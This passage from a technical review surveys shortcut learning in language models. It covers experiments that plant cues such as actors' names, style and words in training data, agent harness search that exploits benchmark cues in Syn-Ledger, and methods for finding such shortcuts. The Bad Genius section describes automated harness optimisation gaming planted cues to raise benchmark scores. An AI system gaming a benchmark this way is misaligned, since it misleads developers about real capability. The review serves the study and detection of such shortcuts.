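Experimenters usually control the frequency and reliability of a planted cue. Frequency is the share of training examples that contain the cue. Reliability, sometimes called purity, is the share of those examples that have the label the cue favours. Suppose somebody adds the word "reportedly" to ten passages in the toy dataset, nine of which have the heuristic label "supported". The cue has a frequency of 1% and a reliability of 90%.

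The earlier cross-entropy argument implies that an ideal model's use of the cue would depend on the cue's reliability, not its frequency. A real model has to learn the association from a limited number of examples, and the cue's frequency determines that number.

A rare cue also has little effect on ordinary test scores. If 1% of test inputs contain the cue, getting all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

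### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. They shortened each review to two sentences. In a small share of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with one chosen name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. They tested each model on about 10,000 other reviews, first with the original names and then with each planted name.

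The table shows results for negative test reviews that contained the name planted in positive ones. The averages come from the published results of four runs per frequency, each with a different pair of actors.

| Frequency of the name in training | Accuracy with original names | Accuracy with the misleading name | Points lost in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% | −1.3, −2.1, 0.7, 5.5 |
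| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% | −0.7, 0.8, −0.5, 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 15.9, 0.8, 0.1, 14.9 |
| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% | 24.1, 51.3, 41.0, 29.6 |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% | 81.8, 67.8, 70.3, 73.1 |

At a frequency of 1%, the models relied on the name almost completely. At 0.1%, or 24 reviews per name, the average loss was still about eight points, but two models lost about 15 points and two lost almost nothing. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have found either a large loss or almost none.

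At a frequency of 0.1%, a name that was only 80% reliable as a cue still lowered accuracy by about four points. That estimate is rough, because the runs differed so much even when the name was perfectly reliable.

Eshuijs and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 processed the names. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. They copied the output of one internal component from the second run into the first and measured how the answer changed. Early layers turned the planted name into features associated with a label. In the last layers, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, then used these features to push the answer towards that label.

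GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the name cannot depend on later words. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore describe the shortcut as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. The model still produces its final answer at the end, where other components can add evidence from the rest of the text.

This pathway explained much, but not all, of the effect. When the researchers copied only its activity into reviews with neutral names, they reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. In one model, switching off the heads cut the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. That model had evidently also learned to recognise sentiment, but the name often determined its answer instead.

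The pathway was clearest when the name was common. At the lowest frequencies, it involved more components, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. The study covers only names and one small model, so other cues may work differently inside a model.

### Words, styles and topics

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of planted cue. It used one- to five-star Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, short texts expressing one of four emotions, and beer reviews with four possible ratings for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

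In the Yelp experiment with a single word, the researchers inserted "honestly" with a probability that rose in steps of 25 percentage points, from 0% for one star to 100% for five stars. They reversed this order in a second test set. The other cues followed the same plan, except in the beer experiment with matching opinions, which paired comments on aroma directly with the palate rating.

The table shows how much macro F1 fell between the ordinary and the reversed test sets. The first five rows use the emotion data, and the last two use the beer reviews.

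| Cue | How the researchers planted it | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Synonyms | One of 15 phrases such as "to be honest" | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Category | A sentence naming a country or a city as the place of writing | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Register | Formal or casual rewriting | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Author | Rewriting in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
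| Topic | Added comments on aroma or on appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Matching opinion | Added comments on aroma with the same rating as the palate | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

BERT relied on every cue. The test used country and city names that were absent from training, so BERT had learned the general difference between the two. The Llama models, also fine-tuned, mostly lost less performance, but they lost a lot when the cue was writing style.

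Some of the loss from style may have occurred because the language model that rewrote the texts changed their emotion as well as their style. GPT-4 rated how well the rewritten emotion texts kept the original attitude, and the average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5, where 4 means 75% similar. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test set was also only 73.7% with the authors' styles, compared with 91.4% with the single word.

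Larger models did not consistently lose fewer points. With the single-word cue in Yelp reviews, Llama 2 7B lost 4 points and Llama 2 13B lost 56, although the larger loss was not statistically significant.

The researchers also weakened the cues in training by multiplying the probabilities by a strength $\lambda$ of 0.8 or 0.6, but kept the full probabilities in the test sets. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary and reversed test sets was as follows.

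| Cue and data | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word, Yelp | 63.4% / 36.4% | 62.8% / 54.2% | 61.4% / 58.6% |
| Single word, emotions | 91.4% / 20.3% | 80.2% / 49.3% | 86.5% / 81.0% |
| Author, emotions | 73.7% / 18.7% | 73.1% / 36.8% | 69.5% / 50.9% |
| Matching opinion, beer | 91.2% / 69.5% | 90.2% / 84.6% | 90.4% / 87.9% |

Even with the cue at full strength, BERT did not rely only on the word "honestly" in the Yelp reviews. A model that predicted five stars for reviews containing the word and one star for all others would score 40% on the ordinary test set and 0% on the reversed one.

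Reliance fell steeply as the cue weakened, but $\lambda$ does not separate frequency from reliability. If all ratings are equally common, 40% of the Yelp reviews that contain "honestly" have five stars at any $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the word rarer and its absence less informative. At full strength, no review without the word has five stars, but at a strength of 0.6, 40% of five-star reviews lack it, so a model has to use the rest of the text to recognise them. For the matching opinions, $\lambda$ is instead the probability that the two ratings match, which is close to reliability as defined above.

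### Sentiment, style and topic in misinformation detection

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that classify news and social media posts as real or false without access to any evidence. They used 16 datasets and two experimental designs.

One design used cues that the texts already contained. Existing classifiers sorted each text by sentiment (positive or negative), style (subjective or neutral) and topic (two groups of subjects). The researchers also sorted the texts by how well GPT-2 predicted them. For each cue, they selected training examples so that the cue matched the label perfectly. For instance, every real text might be negative and every false one positive. The test examples had the opposite pairing. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same number of randomly selected examples.

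On a collection of Twitter rumours, reversing sentiment lowered the accuracy of a DeBERTa classifier from 89.7% to 31.0% in a test of 29 examples. In some datasets accuracy stayed the same or rose, for example from 63.0% to 92.6% when the cue was style, in a test of 27 examples. The test sets in this design had between 2 and 92 examples, and the reported results are the best of five runs. Such small tests cannot show reliably which cue matters most.

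In the other design, Llama 3 8B added a cue by rewriting every text, for example once in a formal tone and once in an informal one. The researchers could pair either version with either label, so they did not have to discard examples. Again, the cue matched every label in training and pointed to the wrong label in the test. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa |
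|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% |

The cue pointed to the wrong label in every test example, so accuracy is the share of examples on which the model went against it. BERT therefore followed the word-choice cue 93% of the time. The models trained with the sentiment cue also became up to 26.7 points more accurate at classifying sentiment in two unrelated datasets, although they had been given no sentiment labels.

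Llama 3's rewriting probably added only a weak cue for age or gender, so the results for those two do not show that the models resist subtle cues. Llama 3 had been told to write as a young or an older person, or as a man or a woman, but three human judges' agreement with the intended versions was close to chance (an average kappa of 0.04, compared with 0.90 for tone and choice of words).

The cues hardly affected two language models that were only prompted, but these models had never trained on the cues. One of them, Mistral, was also right on only 53.9% of the original texts, so its accuracy could not have fallen much.

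In both designs, Wan and colleagues made the cue fit every training label, as location did in the pictures of stars and moons. The experiments therefore show what a model learns when nothing in its training data contradicts the cue, not how much existing misinformation detectors rely on such cues. In the original datasets, sentiment, style and topic were usually distributed similarly among real and false texts, so using them would help a model less in ordinary training.

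### A detectable cue that training did not exploit

A cue is detectable if a classifier can use it to predict the label better than chance, and exploited if a model trained on the task bases its answers on it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) tested for both in GooseReason, a dataset of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason.

A program built each question by hiding a passage in a real document and asking a language model to write plausible but wrong replacements. The correct option is the original passage and every wrong option is machine-written, so a model could learn to recognise machine-written text instead of working out the answer.

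To test whether the difference was detectable, Xin trained classifiers on five simple statistics: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and the mix of parts of speech. The better classifier had an AUROC of 0.562 on 315,499 options. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct option above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.584 for mathematics, 0.583 for other sciences and 0.416 for code.

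Xin inspected ten code questions and found that every wrong option was a copy of the correct code with one small change, such as "<" replaced by ">". But near-identical options should give a result close to 0.5, and with 111,159 code options, 0.416 is too far below that to be chance. Perhaps the classifier learned a pattern from the other subjects that is reversed in code.

To test whether a model would learn to exploit the difference during training, Xin created a control dataset in which a language model had paraphrased every option, both correct and wrong. For code, it changed only variable names, formatting and comments, since a full paraphrase might have corrected the deliberate errors. Xin then trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on the same number of control questions. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the correct letter.

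Both models answered three versions of the same 900 test questions. The third version used the paraphrased options but restored the original wording of one wrong option. Xin expected that a model relying on the cue would choose that option more often, so a larger drop in accuracy from the second version to the third would indicate more reliance.

| Training data | Original options | Paraphrased options | One original wrong option put back | Drop, before rounding |
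|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Paraphrased (control) | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

The model trained on the original data had a slightly smaller drop than the control, so the experiment found no sign that the model had learned to use the detectable difference. Its drop was smaller than the control's for code but larger for the other sciences (6.3 points against 5.0). In mathematics, both models did slightly better after the original wrong option was put back.

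### What the GooseReason experiment could have detected

Training lasted only 60 steps with a batch size of eight, so each model saw at most 480 of its 3,000 training questions. The training method, GRPO, compares a model's answers to the same question, and the model learns only when their rewards differ. Each model gave two answers per question. At 28% accuracy, exactly one would be right at most 40% of the time, so the model learned nothing from most questions.

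The models had also barely learned the task. Both scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options on the two versions used to calculate the drop. In mathematics they scored between 10% and 15% on these versions, which is too low for random guessing. Many replies may not have contained a valid letter, or the models may have chosen some answer positions more often than others.

If the classifier's scores for correct and wrong options followed normal distributions with the same spread, even a model that fully exploited the five statistics, always choosing the highest-scoring option, would be right about 31% of the time, only about six points better than guessing. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two drops is about five points if the four accuracies are treated as independent. The true margin may be smaller because the models answered the same questions, but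 this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Xin trained each model once, and in the experiment with actors' names, single runs at a frequency of 0.1% could give opposite results.

The test may also have raised the accuracy of a model that used the cue, instead of lowering it. In the original training data, text written by GooseReason's generator was always wrong, so a model that had learned to avoid such text would reject the wrong option that Xin put back. The scores on the original options avoid this problem, because a model that exploited the cue should have beaten the control there. The tested model scored 1.6 points lower than the control, with a margin of error of about four points.

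The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong shortcut that a model learns within a few hundred questions. It could easily have missed a weaker effect, or one that develops during longer training. Xin acknowledges the small budget and the single runs. The distinction between detectable and exploited cues holds regardless of this result. The actors' names also illustrate it, since at the lowest frequencies most of the models made little or no use of a cue that the researchers knew was present and perfectly reliable.

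### Searching for a better agent program

A shortcut can also enter a system without changing the model's weights. An AI agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, called a harness, which contains its instructions, memory and rules for searching and using tools. Developers can let a coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly and keep the versions that score best on a benchmark.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, built a benchmark called Syn-Ledger to test whether this search exploits planted cues. Each of its 320 tasks asks for a calculation based on twelve ledger documents, only two of which contain the necessary figures. The researchers planted five cues that made these evidence documents easier to find:

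- a short, regular file name;
- a location near the top of the folder structure;
- an early position in the search results;
- the relevant record near the start of the document;
- a table format instead of an equivalent plain format.

Each of the five cues was present in seven eighths of the evidence documents and half of the others. In each block of 32 tasks, at least 24 of the 64 evidence documents had all five cues, as did 10 of the 320 others. A document with all five therefore had at least a 71% chance of containing evidence, compared with 17% for a document chosen at random. In the neutralised version, each cue and combination of cues was equally common in both kinds of document, while the questions, figures and answers stayed the same.

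Three existing search methods produced these results on 208 tasks that they had not used during the search.

| Agent program | Score with cues | Score with cues neutralised | Gain with cues | Gain with cues neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1% | 19.9% | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| HarnessCompass | 80.5% | 14.7% | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 11.7 | 3.0 |

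Only HarnessEvolve clearly exploited the cues. Neutralising them removed 8.7 points of its gain, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 14.9. Testing on new tasks would not have revealed this, because the new tasks contained the same cues.

The unedited program's score fell much further, by 67 points, but optimisation for the benchmark can't explain this drop because nobody had yet optimised that program. An agent could open files only six times per task and saw three records each time. Without the cues, it needed more of these attempts to find the right records, so the neutralised tasks were also harder. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each program's gain over the unedited one, which cancels any loss that the two programs share.

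### From planted cues to natural ones

Experiments with planted cues show what a model can learn, but not how often models learn shortcuts from natural data. Experimenters choose the cue's frequency and reliability, and the results depend heavily on both. To apply the results to a natural dataset, a researcher would first have to identify the cue and measure how frequent and reliable it is there.

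Natural cues also tend to occur together. In Verma's news corpus, house style appeared throughout the text. When Wan and colleagues selected texts by sentiment, they may have changed the mix of subjects or sources too. Some natural cues are partly relevant, such as "wherein" in patent claims, whereas "honestly" was irrelevant to the rating by design.

None of the five studies planted a cue in the relation between a claim and its evidence. A model can detect an actor's name in one place, but it has to compare two texts to match their subjects. The frequency at which GPT-2 learned the names is therefore weak evidence of how many pairs a model would need to learn subject matching.

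Planted cues can still help check a test meant for natural cues. If Xin had also trained a model on questions with a strong planted cue, the result would have shown whether 60 training steps and 900 test questions were enough to reveal a shortcut.

Natural cues are much harder to identify, as another experiment in *Bad Genius* shows. The researchers optimised an agent program for OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. On 49 questions, the first edited program scored 8.2 points higher than the original. When the researchers changed the field names and structure of the search results but kept the text, it scored 5.1 points lower than the original. They suspected that the program relied on the usual position of units and notes around tables, but moving those as well did not change its average score any further (the 95% interval was about four points either way). The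 gain depended on the format of the search results, but the reason is unknown.

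## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

A mutation test, whether written by a person or a program, checks only a cue that somebody thought of, and that guess can be wrong, as it was with OfficeQA. Other methods search more systematically for patterns in the data that predict the label, for parts of an input that change a trained model's answer, or for both. Somebody still has to decide whether a cue found this way is a fault.

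### Testing every word

The simplest search counts how often each word occurs with each label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a rule for deciding which of these counts matter. They assume that in a language understanding task, no simple feature should predict the label by itself. If $x_i=1$ means that word $i$ is present, then with two labels

$$P(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every } i .$$

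They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their reason is that a word's effect depends on its context. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a film review by that word alone.

The test measures how far a word departs from this condition. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of them with a given label, and that label's expected share is $p_0$, then

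$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} .$$

Suppose a word occurs in 400 claims in a balanced dataset, and 260 of those claims are labelled "supported". Then $\hat p = 0.65$, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.25/400}=0.025$, and $z = 0.15/0.025 = 6$. A score this high would almost never occur by chance for a single word, but a search covers thousands of words. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, so at the usual 1% threshold about 280 would pass by chance. They divided this 1% threshold by the number of words, which raises the required score to about 5.

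The score reflects how certain a correlation is, not how strong it is. The same 65% share in only 20 claims gives $z=1.3$, while a share of 51.5% in 40,000 claims gives $z=6$. The formula also treats occurrences as independent, although a word may occur twice in one example.

Gardner and colleagues also modelled how such correlations arise. In their model, a dataset's builder draws examples from a competency problem. If an example contains a certain word and is labelled "not supported", the builder discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. On average, $1-r$ "not supported" examples with the word remain for every "supported" one, so the share labelled "supported" is $1/(2-r)$. A share of 65% corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.46. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share but makes the imbalance easier to detect, so a larger dataset will have more words above the threshold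 even if its builders were no more biased.

In SNLI, the words above the threshold included "nobody", "cat" and "sleeping" for contradictions and "outdoors" for implied hypotheses. They also included very common words, such as "to" and "for", that appear only slightly more often with one label. A ranking by strength of association alone would miss these.

To check whether models had learned these preferences, the researchers gave a model a single word as the premise or the hypothesis and left the other text empty. For each label, they compared the 50 highest-scoring words with the 50 lowest-scoring. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. The difference was only 2 points for a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so a model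 may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

Like a partial-input baseline, a test of single words can miss subject matching, because that cue depends on both texts.

### Whether an informative word is a shortcut

Eisenstein (2022) objected in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the assumption treats very different words alike. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" tend to occur in positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism.

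Eisenstein also worked out what a dataset would need for no single word to predict the label. In his artificial example, each review names a dish, continues with a phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. For no word to predict the sentiment, negated phrases must make up exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Half of the positive reviews would then have to read like "the pizza wasn't disappointing". A richer grammar adds more such conditions, so real text will almost never meet them all. Eisenstein concludes that a spurious cue must correlate with the label, but that correlation isn't enough to show a cue is spurious, and that identifying the harmful cues takes knowledge of the task.

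Gardner and colleagues had already answered part of this. They accept that "amazing" helps to predict the sentiment of real reviews and that a developer who only wants accurate predictions can use it. Their condition is meant for data that tests whether a system understands how language expresses sentiment. They still make exceptions, such as one in their second dataset, where the task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. A phrase starting with "of" after "have" nearly always belongs to the noun, and they do not count this as an artefact because English grammar all but requires it.

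*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the two kinds of word more precisely. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it with something else that fits the context changes the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example without a given label produces that label. A film's title scores low on both, so a sentiment model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

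A shared subject is like "not" in this respect. A passage can rarely support a claim about the Arlen bridge without mentioning the bridge, but mentioning it is not enough. A claim verifier that ignored the subject would be worse. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) similarly argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in a dataset, while too much discards useful information.

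A tester can replace a film's title and expect the same answer, but replacing "not" should often change the answer. The tester can instead keep the feature and vary the rest, as HANS does with word overlap, but this introduces other differences. Joshi and colleagues tested a large RoBERTa model on sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the first sentence does not imply the second. It got 56.2% of them right in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI, the dataset it had trained on. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the failure.

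Some tools leave a person to decide which patterns are shortcuts. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists patterns of one or two words, with the number of examples each covers and how well it predicts their label. An expert then reads the examples. The researchers developed the tool with the builders of a Chinese test of spatial reasoning, who had noticed that simple models scored as well as people on the test.

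### Patterns longer than a word

Many cues involve a relation between words, such as a "man" in the premise becoming a "woman" in the hypothesis. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search for these by fitting a grammar to the dataset:

1. A program learns a probabilistic grammar from the texts without seeing the labels. For pairs of sentences, one tree generates both, and each of its leaves matches a word in the first sentence with a word in the second or with nothing.
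2. The program finds the most probable tree for every example.
3. It takes each branch that occurs in these trees and calculates the mutual information between the branch and the label, which measures how much the presence of the branch helps to predict the label.
4. It groups the most informative branches by their type and most common label, so that a person can read them as patterns.

In film reviews, the method found numerical ratings, which almost reveal the label. It also found that negative reviews mention the film's length nearly three times as often as positive ones. In SNLI, it found several habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Friedman and colleagues then compared BERT's accuracy on validation examples where a pattern's usual label was correct with its accuracy on those where another label was correct.

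| Pattern | Usual label | Training examples with that label | BERT, usual label correct | BERT, other label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject becomes its opposite (man, woman) | contradicted | 91.1% of 1,235 | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Verb becomes its opposite (standing, sitting) | contradicted | 92.6% of 695 | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Hypothesis adds an adjective | neutral | 72.1% of 1,945 | 94.4% | 69.2% |
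| Subject becomes more general (man, person) | implied | 45.7% of 9,009 | 92.5% | 80.3% |

Some figures in the last column depend on very few examples. If the verb pattern was as common in the validation data as in training, only about a dozen pairs with that pattern had another label. Those pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

The researchers therefore edited examples to add a pattern without making its usual label correct. For instance, where a premise mentioned black dogs, they added the word "white" before "ball" in a hypothesis about the dogs playing. BERT wrongly switched to "contradicted" in 71.1% of 281 cases, which suggests that it responds to opposite adjectives even when they describe different things. A case counted as a failure if BERT failed on any of its edited versions, so the failure rate for a single edit may be lower. The expected labels also came from rules.

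The grammar patterns predicted BERT's errors better than simpler versions that recorded only which words occurred in each sentence. But the amount of computation grows with the cube of each text's length, so Friedman and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths in words multiply to less than 225. A ten-word claim could have at most 22 words of evidence, which rules out most passages. The method also assumes that one tree can describe both texts, which suits a caption and its rewording better than a claim and a paragraph.

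### Scoring the words behind an answer

Attribution methods start from a trained model. They give every word in an input a score for its contribution to the model's answer. The simplest is occlusion, which replaces a word with a blank and measures the change in the output:

$$a(t_i) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } t_i) .$$

Integrated gradients, another common method, moves the input gradually from a blank to the real text and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Other methods use a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each word.

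Scoring each word by how much the output changes when that word is blanked can mislead when cues are redundant. Suppose a model answers "supported" whenever a claim and a passage share any content word, and both texts contain "Arlen" and "bridge". Blanking either word leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and both words score zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the overlap. Blanking a word also produces text unlike anything in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

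A list of important words also omits how the words are related. Friedman and colleagues give two examples that BERT got wrong. Integrated gradients highlighted individual words, while the grammar identified a phrase that only one of the sentences contained. When the researchers deleted the phrase, BERT answered correctly. Two examples cannot establish which method is better in general, and the researchers say a fair comparison is difficult because attribution methods do not define patterns explicitly. Attribution scores also apply to one answer at a time, so someone has to read many of them to notice a recurring shortcut. A tester can check an attribution method on a model with a planted cue, where the word that should score highest is known.

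### UNMASK, from candidate cues to edited examples

A pattern in the data may have no effect on the model, and a word that affects one answer may not be part of any pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, connect the two kinds of evidence. Their main experiment searched MNLI for cues and tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on it:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 examples in batches, without labels, and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
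2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description. After the removal of faulty and duplicate patterns, 172 remained.
3. A statistical test found the patterns that predict a label, with a correction for the number of tests, and repeated the result on held-out examples. The ten best went forward.
4. For each pattern, the researchers checked whether the model predicted the associated label too often when the pattern was present but that label was wrong.
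5. GPT-4o rewrote examples so that the pattern disappeared and the correct label stayed the same. The code confirmed the removal. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new pair without being told the expected label, and a program compared the two. If they differed, GPT-4o tried again.
6. The researchers measured the change in the model's probability for the associated label. A cue counted as confirmed if the average fell by more than three percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

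The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association. The changes in probability appear to come from BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts share more than two words | implied | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| The texts share more than half their words | implied | 3.18 | −13.2 | both |
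| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradicted | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "Is" or a similar word in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradicted | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradicted | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

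The method confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The only pattern it confirmed for neither model had the highest odds ratio, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But the test of this pattern used only 27 edited pairs and had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. RoBERTa's results are better evidence for their point, because its probabilities fell by less than three points on the same edited examples for three patterns that clearly affected BERT.

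The search was also not fully independent. GPT-4o's instructions mentioned word overlap and length ratios as things the code could check, and four of the ten final patterns are of these kinds. GPT-4o may also have read about MNLI's well-known artefacts during training. The search cannot find cues that no short piece of code can express, such as topic and writing style. This could matter, because planted style cues strongly affected BERT and Llama models in the earlier experiments.

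For sentiment, UNMASK found words such as "superb" and "terrible" with average odds ratios of about 5, higher than that of negation in MNLI. The z-test would flag many of these words as artefacts. UNMASK could test 13 of these patterns on BERT and confirmed none as shortcuts. When GPT-4o expressed the same opinion in other words, BERT still recognised it, and the probabilities fell by less than one point on average. BERT may well use "superb" without depending on it. This fits Eisenstein's view that such words are legitimately informative.

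The results for toxic comments are harder to interpret. All ten patterns passed, and the largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". But an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "superb" is part of praise. GPT-4o also removed all the patterns in a comment together where it could, so the drop for any one pattern is an upper limit on that pattern's effect. When GPT-4o removed patterns one at a time, interjections no longer had a clear effect on BERT.

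### Explanation-guided metamorphic testing

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) starts from individual answers instead of patterns in the dataset. An attribution method selects the word that contributed most to a correct answer, and a language model removes the word or replaces it with a weaker one, for example "superb" with "good". In a second kind of edit, the language model inserts a distracting word taken from examples that the tested model got wrong. An edit exposes a failure if it changes the tested model's answer but not the meaning of the text.

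One automatic filter checks meaning with a language inference model and accepts an edit only if the old and new texts imply each other. A second checks wording with GPT-2 and rejects edits that make the text much less predictable to that model.

The experiments tested four small fine-tuned models on film reviews, news topics and software issue reports. Deleting the highest-scoring word changed DistilBERT's answer on 17.57% of film reviews, but the rate was 1.71% when only edits that passed both filters counted. Across all models and datasets, rewriting the text with the language model exposed failures in 4.27% of cases after filtering, compared with 1.48% for deletion.

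Using attribution to choose the word contributed much less than writing the edits better. With rewriting, the failure rate was 4.63% when the word to remove or weaken was chosen by occlusion, the best of the attribution methods, and 3.91% when it was chosen at random. For inserted words, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, too close to tell apart.

Some failures do point to shortcuts. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Deleting the word "bug" from issue reports that clearly described an error removed the predicted label "bug". UNMASK starts with an explicit pattern and measures its average effect. Chen and Besenk instead found these shortcuts by reading the failures, which can reveal cues that nobody proposed, including ones that are hard to write as code.

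### Edits that change the correct answer

A machine-made edit may change the true label, in which case a model that correctly changes its prediction will appear to have failed. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A reader could reasonably call the new sentence negative, but it passes both filters because the meaning filter only requires a probability of implication above 0.08 in each direction.

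Chen and Besenk measured such errors by asking crowd workers about 383 edits. The workers judged that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the meaning filter kept their label. The published counts give 73% as printed, and 94.7% only if two column headings are swapped. The paper's text fits the higher figure, since it describes a strict filter that also rejects many valid edits.

Ravuru and Srivastava had one person check 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from the toxic comments. The label was still correct in 94, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Even a few wrong labels could matter, because UNMASK is used to find small average changes. Suppose 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a good model's probability of contradiction rightly fell from 90% to 10% on each. These edits alone would lower the average by eight points, about as much as the whole effect of negation.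 The actual effect of wrong labels is probably smaller, because the five MNLI errors were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". RoBERTa's predictions also changed little on three of the patterns, which suggests that those edits rarely altered the label.

Sometimes an edit keeps the label but does not remove the cue. In UNMASK's main illustration, the original hypothesis is that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form, "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis is that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form". The code for negation detects "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. A confirmed effect may therefore come from particular negative words rather than negation in general.

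### Unnatural text and biased checkers

A model can also fail because an edit reads badly. The crowd workers judged 95.5% of the language model's removals and weakenings fluent, but only 43.5% of plain deletions and 21.7% of random insertions. Even among edits that passed the predictability filter, they judged only 76% fluent.

Even a fluent edit can make a pair much harder to judge. To remove the pattern "the texts share more than two words", GPT-4o has to reword most of the pair, and recognising a paraphrase takes more than matching words. Part of the 15-point drop for this pattern may come from that added difficulty.

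Checkers can be biased too. Suppose a language inference model relies on "not" to recognise contradictions, and so does the model that checks the edits. When a rewrite expresses a contradiction without "not", the checker wrongly labels it neutral and discards it. The tested model would have failed on this example, but the failure is never counted. The checker can also wrongly accept an edit that changes the true label if both models fail to detect the change.

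Ravuru and Srivastava reduced this risk by using models from different families to write and check the edits and by hiding the expected label from the checker. On examples chosen because people disagree about them, Qwen3-32B matched the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. Models from different families may still share shortcuts, since they learn from much of the same text. Ravuru and Srivastava's human audit covered only accepted edits, so it could not detect valid edits that the checker had rejected. Chen and Besenk's study included rejected edits, and on the reading that gives 94.7%, 66 of the 108 edits that the meaning filter rejected had kept their label.

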